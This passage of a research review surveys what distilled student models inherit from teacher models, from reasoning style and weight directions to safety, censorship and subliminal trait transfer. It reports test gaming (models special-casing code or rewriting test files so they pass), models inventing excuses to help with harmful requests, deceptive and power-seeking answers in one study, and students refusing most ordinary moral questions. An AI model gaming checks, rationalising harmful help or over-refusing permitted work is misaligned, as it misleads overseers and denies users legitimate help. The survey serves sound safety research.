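The chemistry student also avoided one of its teacher's main faults. The dataset often omits the reagent that drives a reaction. When Kimi K3 had to predict the products of such reactions, it usually answered that nothing would happen. On reductions, a common class of reaction, 413 of its 445 wrong answers repeated an ingredient. Only 6 of the fully trained student's 257 wrong answers did so, and it got 43.8% of reductions right, against 2.6% for Kimi K3. When Kimi K3 wrote the traces, it could see the product and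 explained how it formed, so the fault never entered the training data. Aneesh and colleagues' student therefore closely resembles its training data, and it resembles its teacher only where the data do.

### Tracing each sentence to its source

Counting phrases measures only one habit. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace where each sentence in a distilled student's answers comes from. The student answers problems it hasn't seen in training, and the researchers split its answers into sentences. They then feed each answer to the teacher, the base model and the distilled student, and record the probability each model gives to every token.

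For a sentence $a$ with $n$ tokens, the sentence probability is the geometric mean

$$p(a) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ given everything before it. If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its score is 0.71. Multiplying the three would give 0.36, and would make long sentences look improbable merely because they are long. Working with whole sentences also helps when the teacher and the student split text into different tokens.

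Each sentence now has three scores: $p_T$ from the teacher, $p_B$ from the base model and $p_D$ from the distilled student. The researchers sort the sentences with two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, applying these rules in order:

1. If all three scores lie within $\alpha$ of one another, the sentence is *shared*.
2. If $p_T - p_B > \beta$, it is a *teacher* sentence.
3. If $p_B - p_T > \beta$, it is a *student* sentence, meaning one that the base model favoured.
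4. Otherwise it is *boosted*. The teacher and the base model give it similar scores, but the distilled student's score differs, and is usually higher.

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible. They chose $\beta$ separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, to keep the types as distinct as possible. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.15$, some invented scores for sentences like those in the pen problem would sort as follows:

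| Sentence | Teacher | Base model | Distilled student | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Each group costs £2, so 4 × 2 = 8." | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Shared |
| "First, how many groups of three?" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.65 | Teacher |
| "The answer is £8." | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Student |
| "Wait, let me check that." | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Boosted |

The researchers applied the method to three open models. Two were students of DeepSeek-R1, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The third, LIMO-v2, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on only 800 traces from several teachers, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The test problems came from AIME 2024 and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

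In all three models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned what to do. The 7-billion-parameter model also switched largely to teacher sentences after about 4,000 tokens. Its base model could only handle texts of roughly that length, so it had presumably learned few patterns of its own for longer texts. The other two started from base models that could handle much longer texts, and neither showed this switch.

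In the two smaller models, correct answers contained more teacher sentences and wrong answers contained more boosted ones. LIMO-v2's correct answers instead had more teacher sentences early on and more boosted sentences later. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation also activates habits the base model already had, some of which are not worth activating.

Many of those habits look like careful reasoning. The researchers classified sentences by function and found more checking and more changes of approach among boosted sentences than among shared or student ones. Nearly all shared sentences carried out a step of the solution. So a distilled model that writes "Wait, let me check that" may be using its base model's own phrase more often than before.

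With so few models studied, I would not take the link between boosted habits and wrong answers as proof that the habits cause mistakes.

Wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems, and a model may hesitate more on those regardless of how it was trained. The "boosted" label also doesn't show whether a habit came from the teacher or the base model, because both give a boosted sentence similar scores.

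The method detects something specific to the real teacher. Liu and colleagues took a student of DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-120b as the supposed teacher. Teacher sentences then became the rarest type and student sentences relatively common.

The researchers also used the idea to choose training data. When a problem had several traces from the same teacher, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four combinations of teacher, student and dataset, this raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. It also beat a method that selects traces close to what the student would write itself. But length may explain much of the gain. In the one combination where they tested this, choosing the longest trace raised the average from 56.2% to 57.9%, while counting teacher sentences raised it to 58.7%.

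### The order of work

A student might copy its teacher's sentences and still organise its work differently. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how models organise a solution, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a list of moves between them. A move can be a calculation, a return to an earlier step to verify it, or a return to try something else.

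Two measures compare a pair of traces:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{tree}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T, T')}{\max(|V|, |V'|)}, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{moves}} = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, P').$$

TED is the number of steps one must insert or delete to turn one tree into the other, and $|V|$ and $|V'|$ are the sizes of the trees. The table $P$ records how often each kind of move follows each other kind. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two such tables. It averages their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + P')$:

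$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, M).$$

The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-14B and with the student that DeepSeek had built from that Qwen model. The tests were MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | Base model | Distilled student |
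|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, tree | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500, moves | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, moves | 0.873 | 0.905 |

On MATH-500, distillation closed 47% of the gap to a perfect match in moves, but only 5% of the gap in trees. On the Game of 24, it closed 25% and 10%. Two runs of DeepSeek-R1 wouldn't match each other perfectly either, so these percentages understate the progress. The student seems to have learned the teacher's pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking better than the teacher's way of dividing up a problem.

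The gain of 0.013 in tree similarity is too small to mean much, because human judges accepted only about 80% of the extracted structures for MATH-500. But a separate test without any training gave a similar result. When Zeng and colleagues put more of DeepSeek-R1's traces into the prompts of two other models, the models' moves became steadily more like DeepSeek-R1's, while their trees showed no clear trend.

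Similar copying appears in programming. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. One agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is Qwen2.5-32B trained on recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale grouped recurring sequences of actions into procedures and measured how differently two agents used them, again with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical use and 1 means no overlap.

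The student and its teacher were 0.25 apart. By comparison, models from different generations of one family were 0.518 apart on average, and a single model differed from itself by 0.533 when run in two different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. The student and its teacher also shared their most distinctive pair of actions: creating a new file and immediately running a test. The teacher overused this pair by a factor of 9.7 and the student by a factor of 6.0.

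The comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B before training, so it can't show how much training changed the student. Both agents also ran in the same harness, SWE-agent, which would make them more alike. The harness can't fully explain their similarity, though, because most of the other Claude and GPT agents ran in it too.

The student also remained recognisable. A classifier given only an agent's procedures identified the correct agent 85.7% of the time, and SWE-agent-LM-32B was one of the two easiest to identify. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedures may help a student succeed, but the evidence is weak, since successful sessions shared 20.4% of the teacher's characteristic tool use and failed ones shared 19.3%.

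### Attention and weights

Two models can behave alike for different internal reasons, so some researchers have looked inside them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) studies which sentences of a trace a model attends to most. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, repeatedly attend to a few sentences, often ones that plan the work or express doubt. The researchers call these influential sentences thought anchors.

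Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is itself a student of DeepSeek-R1, and their student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models read the same 128 traces by the teacher. The researchers ranked the sentences by the attention each model gave them, then repeated this after training the student on the teacher's traces:

| Agreement with the teacher | Before distillation | After distillation |
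|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, overlap of top five | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| General knowledge, rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| General knowledge, overlap of top five | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one list. A rise from 0.33 to 0.41 means the two lists of five share about 2.9 sentences instead of 2.5. Most of the agreement therefore existed before distillation, probably because some sentences matter to any reader of the trace. Hartman and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the student inherits its teacher's anchors. They didn't train a comparison student on another teacher's traces, so part of the increase may come from practice with long reasoning in general.

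Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for the place in a student's weights that holds a long or short solution style. They needed teachers that differed in little else, so they blended the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{long}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{short}}.$$

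As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, solutions get shorter, and at some point the teacher writes almost no reasoning before its answer. The researchers built three series of teachers in this way and trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on each. Within a series, every student learned from solutions to the same problems.

All the students used LoRA at rank 16, so training could change each weight matrix in at most 16 directions. Students whose teachers still thought had about 5 to 8 of those directions in common. If the columns of $V$ are these shared directions, at right angles and of length one, then

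$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

removes them from the LoRA addition $\Delta W$ and keeps the rest. On MATH-500, the averages over all nine combinations of teacher series and student were:

| Student | Words such as "wait" per 1,000 | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on long solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same student, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
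| Trained on short solutions | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

Removing a few directions from the student eliminated most of the long style it had copied. Its answers were then close to the base model's, so it had kept the base model's way of answering through training.

It is less certain how special these directions are. Removing directions outside the shared set left at least half of the hesitation words on average. But removing the largest directions in the update, or random directions within it, was often nearly as effective as removing the shared ones. Kim and colleagues found that removing the shared directions was clearly more effective than removing the largest ones in only four of the nine combinations. In the others, the shared directions may simply contain most of what training added.

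Length and thinking are also hard to separate. In two of the three series, solutions shortened most when the teacher stopped thinking. In the third, solutions halved in length over one interval while the teacher still thought in its usual format. Students kept about 55% of the shared directions over that interval, but only 17% over the next, when the thinking stopped. This suggests the directions reflect more than length, but the evidence comes from only one series of teachers. Kim and colleagues also warn that full fine-tuning may not produce such a compact region.

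### Thinking with the thinking mode off

Some models, such as Qwen3, can answer with or without a separate thinking stage. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a method that uses Qwen3 as both student and teacher. The student answers with thinking off. The teacher is a copy of Qwen3 that has thinking on and can see a correct solution, and it scores the student's tokens as in on-policy distillation. The method's inventors expected the student to benefit from the solution.

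To check this, the researchers removed the solution or replaced it with one for a different problem. They also tried a teacher with thinking off. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on three mathematics contests when it answered with thinking off.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
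| A solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The correct solution gave no advantage. The student improved only when its teacher was in thinking mode, and its answers show why. It reasoned in the first person and gave an answer, then often wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open, and followed it with a clean solution. Across the models tested, this marker appeared in up to 69.9% of answers after training with a thinking teacher, at most 6.7% with a non-thinking one, and none before training. Answers also became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long.

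The student already had the whole habit in its weights before training. Distillation taught it to use that habit in a mode meant to exclude it. Similarly, the boosted sentences in Liu's students were already familiar to their base models. A developer who looked only at the scores would see a large improvement and might not notice that the switch between modes no longer worked properly.

A separate teacher had a larger effect in another model family. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, gained 3.6 points with a copy of itself as the teacher and 13.8 points with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a related model trained to reason at length.

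### Copying the form without the function

Students can also reproduce the look of long reasoning and gain little or nothing from it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, students scored lower after training than before in 41 of 54 combinations of student, teacher series and blend. Those trained on the longest solutions did worst. Their training examples averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but their answers ran to 2,800 to 7,000 tokens. They had learned to write "wait", but often not how to finish an answer, and they got stuck in loops in 14% to 80% of cases.

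An attempt to transplant the style had a similar result. Kim and colleagues added the shared directions, at double strength, to students trained on short solutions. Hesitation words returned early in the answers, but the share of answers the students completed fell from 83–95% to about 0.1% in two of the three teacher series and to 13.5% in the third. The models were very small, and the researchers note that larger ones may recover from such problems with more training data.

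Larger students can show a milder version of the same thing. The DeepSeek students that Zeng and colleagues examined explored more approaches and checked their work more often than their base models did, but the share of their attempts that led to a correct answer didn't improve.

Aneesh and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the chemistry student to consider alternatives. After the first stage of training, this prompt raised its rate of backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but accuracy stayed the same within the margin of error. The student rarely examined a real alternative. Even under prompts like this one, only 7% to 11% of its traces mentioned two or more different molecules beyond the ingredients.

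The researchers also told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It then abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. When they neutrally asked it to review its work, it abandoned 3% to 6% of the correct ones. The criticism lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage of training and 9.2 after the last, while the student's normal rate of backtracking hardly changed. How often a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how well it can judge an objection.

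Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student never learned when and how to revise an answer because its training traces contained so few examples of revision. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it by training a student on traces with real corrections. The original Qwen3-8B isn't a useful comparison either, since it solved only 1.2% of the reactions and so had almost no correct answers to abandon.

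A stronger student learned far more from the same traces. Training on them raised Qwen3.8-27B from 26.3% to 79.0%, above Kimi K3's own 57.4%. On reactions that form heterocycles (rings containing at least one atom other than carbon), it reached 42.7%, while Qwen3-8B never got above 1%. The traces evidently contained chemistry that Qwen3-8B could not learn, even though it had copied their style almost perfectly.

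The short style may even have helped the larger model. Before training, it finished thinking within a 16,384-token limit in only 40.8% of its answers. Afterwards it needed a few hundred tokens. Nobody has tested whether the larger model also gives up correct answers when told they are wrong, because those experiments used only the smaller student.

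## Do values travel in reasoning that a reader can see?

A reasoning trace can show what a model cares about as well as how it works through a problem. In the pen problem, the model considered what the grader wanted. In other traces, a model weighs a user's possible motives, mentions a rule, or looks for a way to satisfy a test. Developers usually keep a trace if its answer is correct, even if it contains a bad idea that the model didn't act on. An experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, suggests that keeping such a trace isn't always harmless.

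### Honest answers with hack-minded reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, posted on LessWrong, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tried to train a reward hacker without using any examples of hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini short coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 from the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, the model has to special-case its code to return the wrong answer for those inputs, which the researchers counted as a hack.

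They made the training data in three steps:

1. They added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem, that encouraged hacking: "Make sure you pass the tests, even if you must special-case your solution". With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and had a language model look for any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions with their traces.
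3. They deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples as if it had been answering the bare problem.

The prompt therefore influenced the traces but was missing when the student learned from them. A comparison student had standard training, with the prompt in place.

On new problems of the same kind, the student trained without the prompt hacked significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. The comparison student hacked less often than the original, as expected after training on honest solutions. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the first student hacked nearly as often as one that had standard training on only hacks. That last comparison may make the effect look stronger than it is because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, a student that always sees the prompt in training may learn to hack only when told to.

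The deleted prompt's effects were still visible in the traces. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it wrote, "I could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", and then gave the correct program. In another, it said it would comply with the faulty tests, but its code didn't. Most traces looked more innocent than these. When a reader asked for a random sample of ten, the lead author judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

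Training a model on honest solutions can make it hack more often, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 10% of the model's traces dwell on passing the tests, and that it hacks after 50% of these traces and 5% of the others. It then hacks 9.5% of the time. Training on honest solutions might lower the two rates to 30% and 4%, but raise the share of traces that dwell on the tests to 50%. The model would then hack 17% of the time, even though each kind of trace leads to a hack less often than before.

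This explanation assumes that answers follow traces, and other evidence suggests they often do. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into three models' traces to steer the models away from something they normally included in over 99% of their answers. With the hints, DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% or 44% of cases, depending on the kind of hint, and the Qwen models in fewer than 15%.

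The hacking tendency could also have passed through statistical patterns that no reader would notice, as in the number lists that Nief and colleagues used. This subliminal learning tends to depend on teacher and student sharing a base model. To test for it, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same GPT-4o-mini examples. Afterwards, GPT-4o hacked more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after standard training on the same examples. Something in the data had the same effect on different models, and the visible talk about tests is the obvious candidate. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may also have contributed. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal wrote that both probably contribute and that researchers still need to separate their effects.

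Nobody has run the most useful check, which is to train a student on the same programs without their traces. If the hacking disappeared, the traces would be responsible. The result comes from a small dataset covering one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The multiple-choice version does rule out hidden hacks, because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge was needed. The teacher was GPT-4o-mini acting on an instruction, rather than a model with a lasting disposition to hack.

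The reverse swap seems to work too. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them under one that permits it. This made models less likely to special-case their code or flatter users, which suggests that good intentions, as well as bad ones, can survive the deletion of a prompt.

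### When a few real hacks get through

Filters for correct results can also let actual hacks through. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 traces for this task, and when it couldn't find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test so that everything passed. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, and about 1.2% of those were hacks.

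Students trained on these traces almost never hacked at first. Later reinforcement learning rewarded them for passing the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in over 96% of cases. The same model didn't learn to hack when it went through reinforcement learning without first training on the traces. The trace-trained model also used o4-mini's method of disabling the test, while a smaller Qwen model that discovered hacking without a teacher changed the target number instead. Llama-3.1-8B never took up hacking, even after training on the same traces.

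This is evidence that a student can pick up a teacher's specific way of cheating and not show it until later. It doesn't show that the reasoning passed on the habit, because the submitted code in these examples was also a hack.

### Refusals before and after training

Researchers have measured refusal of harmful requests most often among the values of students of reasoning models. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 DeepSeek traces about mathematics, code and general reasoning, with no harmful content. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared a wide range of published reasoning models with the models they were built from. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, with separate groups for models fine-tuned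 on traces, distilled from a stronger teacher, and trained with reinforcement learning.

| Study | Models | Harmful requests fulfilled before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Yong and Bach | Reasoning models of several kinds | Under 5% | 60–95% |
| Kini and colleagues | Distilled models | 20% | 80% |

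The studies used different requests and different standards for what counts as harmful, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also concludes that simple distillation for reasoning generally makes models less safe.

There are exceptions. When Zhu and colleagues trained other models on the same traces, Ministral 3 didn't fulfil more harmful requests, and Gemma 3's safety test results were mixed. Neither of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced the pattern of lower safety with intact reasoning. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, in Chinese, DeepSeek's distilled students were 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, but gave somewhat fewer harmful answers.

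Students can also refuse too much. The models that Kini and colleagues classed as fine-tuned on traces refused to give a verdict on 83% of short, ordinary moral questions, up from 0.5% before training. They also refused over 70% of factual questions about recent events. Their toxicity score under a neutral prompt also rose, from 17.7% to 41.9%. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell when to refuse than like a new set of values.

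### Did the student learn it or lose something?

A student that stops refusing requests may have learned to comply from its teacher, or it may have lost some of its own safety training, which fine-tuning can weaken even when the data is unrelated. Comparing the student with the base model can't distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the evidence suggests that models lose values they already had, rather than copying their teacher's. Yong and Bach found that reasoning models often talk themselves into helping with harmful requests. For example, a model asked how to steal credit card details from a shop may suppose that the user is a security professional. The researchers searched the 1,000 reasoning traces used to train the s1.1 models for the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so s1.1 did not copy these excuses from its teacher. Models trained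 only by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's traces, made similar excuses. Kini and colleagues found that toxicity also rose under reinforcement learning, though less than after fine-tuning on traces.

Training on a teacher's refusals doesn't reliably make a student safer either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's responses to harmful requests became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Excluding refusals in borderline cases from the training data substantially reduced this effect.

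Despite this loss, the models can still recognize harmful requests. Those that Yong and Bach tested classified 95–99% of the harmful requests as unsafe when asked. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that, after training, a simple classifier could still tell from a model's internal activations whether a request was harmful, but could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Yong and Bach also found that adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data brought its refusal rate above 95%. Since so few examples restored refusal, the original training had probably not erased the disposition to refuse.

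Thinking at length may account for part of the change. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, switched thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 models, without any further training. With thinking on, the share of harmful answers rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the one with 32 billion. A student that thinks before it answers may therefore look less safe than a base model that doesn't, even if the two have the same values.

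Yan and colleagues also come closest to isolating what the traces contribute. They trained eight models on mathematics problems and compared this with a task that used the same inputs but only required copying earlier text. In a second comparison, GPT-4o-mini edited the traces for one set of problems in two ways. One version removed habits such as seeking quick confirmation, relying on familiar options and following instructions only partly. The other introduced them. Averaged over the eight models, the share of harmful answers changed as follows:

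| Training data | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Copying task with the same inputs | −0.05 |
| Mathematics with reasoning | +5.27 |
| Traces with the lazy habits removed | +1.8 |
| Traces with the lazy habits introduced | +14.9 |

The first comparison is weaker than it looks because copying is easy for a language model, so the training loss is small and the weights may hardly change. The copying task therefore doesn't show what other kinds of demanding fine-tuning would do. The second comparison is better because it used the same problems and traces of similar length. Seven of the eight models gave more harmful answers after training on the lazy traces than on the cleaned ones. The traces contained nothing harmful, so the way a mathematics problem is approached in a trace can affect how a student later responds to a dangerous request. The results still varied a lot, and Mixtral-8x7B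 became 29 points worse even after training on the cleaned traces.

These habits came from an editor, and there is less evidence that a teacher's own refusal habits reach its students. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether DeepSeek's distilled Llama student refused depended on the first sentence of its trace. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen student, which has a different base model but the same teacher, showed the same pattern. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually over the trace. The shared teacher is a plausible reason for the similarity between the two students, but confirming it would require testing a student of another teacher, trained on the same problems.

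The large safety losses in published student models seem to come mainly from weakened safety training and the switch to long thinking. The content of the traces affects their size. None of these studies compared students of a cautious teacher with students of a permissive one on the same harmless problems, so how much students acquire from a teacher's own attitude to harm is still unknown.

### Political topics

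DeepSeek-R1 avoids many political questions about China, so its students are a natural place to look for inherited politics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors but that three models from other developers did not treat as harmful. When asked the same questions, the six students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or about 15 to 30 questions.

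In a few of these cases, the student wrote "I'm DeepSeek-R1, an AI assistant" in its trace and then refused to answer. Most of these refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. Naseh and colleagues suspect that a few censored answers ended up in the students' training data.

To see how many such answers a student needs to pick up the habit, they added examples of R1's censored responses about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning traces and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 10 examples, the student gave censored answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. The habit also spread to other political topics, while scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. Since students can evidently learn this avoidance from a few examples, its near absence in DeepSeek's own students suggests that their training data contained little of it.

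That result is weaker than it may seem. When R1 censors a question, it typically leaves its thinking block empty and gives a refusal or a stock answer in praise of China, so there is no political reasoning for a student to copy. Traces about algebra are unlikely to contain any either. Naseh and colleagues also counted only refusals and stock answers, so they would have missed a student that discussed Taiwan at length but from a slightly different angle than its base model.

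No controlled study of political slant seems to exist. Such a study would need mathematics, code or science traces from teachers with different political leanings. The evidence so far fits the expectation that a teacher's politics rarely pass through such traces, but it comes from a single teacher, whose politics showed mostly in answers it gave without reasoning.

### Separating the trace from the answer

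Safe answers, like correct ones, can come with reasoning that a developer would not want to pass on. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that attacks still often succeeded against models trained on DeepSeek-R1's safe responses to harmful requests. Some of the traces in those responses showed no awareness of the danger, while others acknowledged it and then elaborated on the harmful request anyway. Removing every trace with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, whereas filtering by answers alone would have kept all of it.

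The opposite mismatch also occurs. After Yong and Bach trained s1.1 on safety examples, about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for helping, even though the model went on to refuse. A reader who judged this student by its traces would think it less safe than it is.

Few experiments vary the reasons and the verdict separately. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) does so for ordinary safety training. It trains some models only on statements that the model won't help, some only on explanations of why a request is harmful, and some on both. With 1,024 examples, all three versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 3% of harmful requests. But the version trained only on refusal statements answered just 24% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 71% for the version trained only on explanations and 36% for the version trained on both. The model learned what to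 look for in a request from the explanations, but mostly learned to refuse from the refusal statements.

Training on answers alone can also change a model's values. In *Thought Crime*, researchers fine-tuned reasoning models on malicious behaviour with their thinking switched off. When the researchers switched it back on, the models gave deceptive answers and expressed a desire for tyrannical control. So when a student is trained on both traces and answers, a change in its values could come from either. For the perfect-labels experiment, the lead author has suggested having another model rewrite each trace from the problem and the finished program alone. The training data would then contain the same honest code without the original concern about passing the tests.

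## Can a student inherit a trait that its training data never mention?

A student may still pick up its teacher's trait after a developer deletes every remark about graders from the reasoning traces and throws out traces that discuss politics or make excuses for a harmful request. The clearest demonstrations use training data with no subject, such as lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Later papers that repeat the main experiment, such as the one by Nief and colleagues, describe four steps:

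1. The researchers gave a model a favourite animal through its system prompt, for example "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discarded every answer that was badly formatted or contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, learned to predict the remaining numbers through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then asked this student about its favourite animal.

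The student came to prefer owls, although it had trained only on numbers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the filter removed 23–38% of the teacher's answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. In Nief's version with wolves, students trained with the LoRA setting that worked best under the model's usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

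Cloud and colleagues also tested more worrying traits and other kinds of training data. As Askin and colleagues recount, students of a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or malicious answers, became misaligned themselves when trained on its number lists, code or mathematical reasoning traces.

The results were uneven across models and animals. Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The numbers can carry information about the teacher even when the student doesn't pick up its preference. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number lists. In the standard set-up, 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered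 named the right animal. The method also worked on some datasets from which students had learned no preference.

It is less clear what an owl-loving student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the student may have acquired its teacher's liking for owls or only a more active concept of owls. Either would make it answer "owl" more often, so experiments with an owl-loving teacher can't distinguish between them. The transfer also isn't very precise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students trained on number lists often shift towards traits similar to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own.

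### Skills, triggers and cheating

A more active concept can't easily explain a new skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether students could learn to count letters from text unrelated to counting. They trained a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to say how often a given letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words. The teacher then answered everyday instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and the researchers removed anything related to letters or spelling. They trained the student, a copy of the original model, on 11,000 of the remaining answers.

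The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A comparison student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%. The gain was larger when LoRA could change only the attention weights of both teacher and student. In that version the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

Dubiński and colleagues then tried simpler ways to produce the same skill. Their best system prompt raised accuracy only to 29.8%. They also trained a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations, directly on counting examples. It reached 48.8% accuracy but failed on every count from 11 to 15, which were outside the teacher's training range. The student got 11.1% of those right, which is low but suggests that it had learned something broader than the steering vector provided.

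A harder test used a function that the student could not have known. The researchers built a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The student was trained on 250,000 of the teacher's word lists and 10,000 ordinary answers, none of which contained digits or words from the task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is as good as always guessing the average, the teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. A simple linear formula fitted to the real data scored 0.27.

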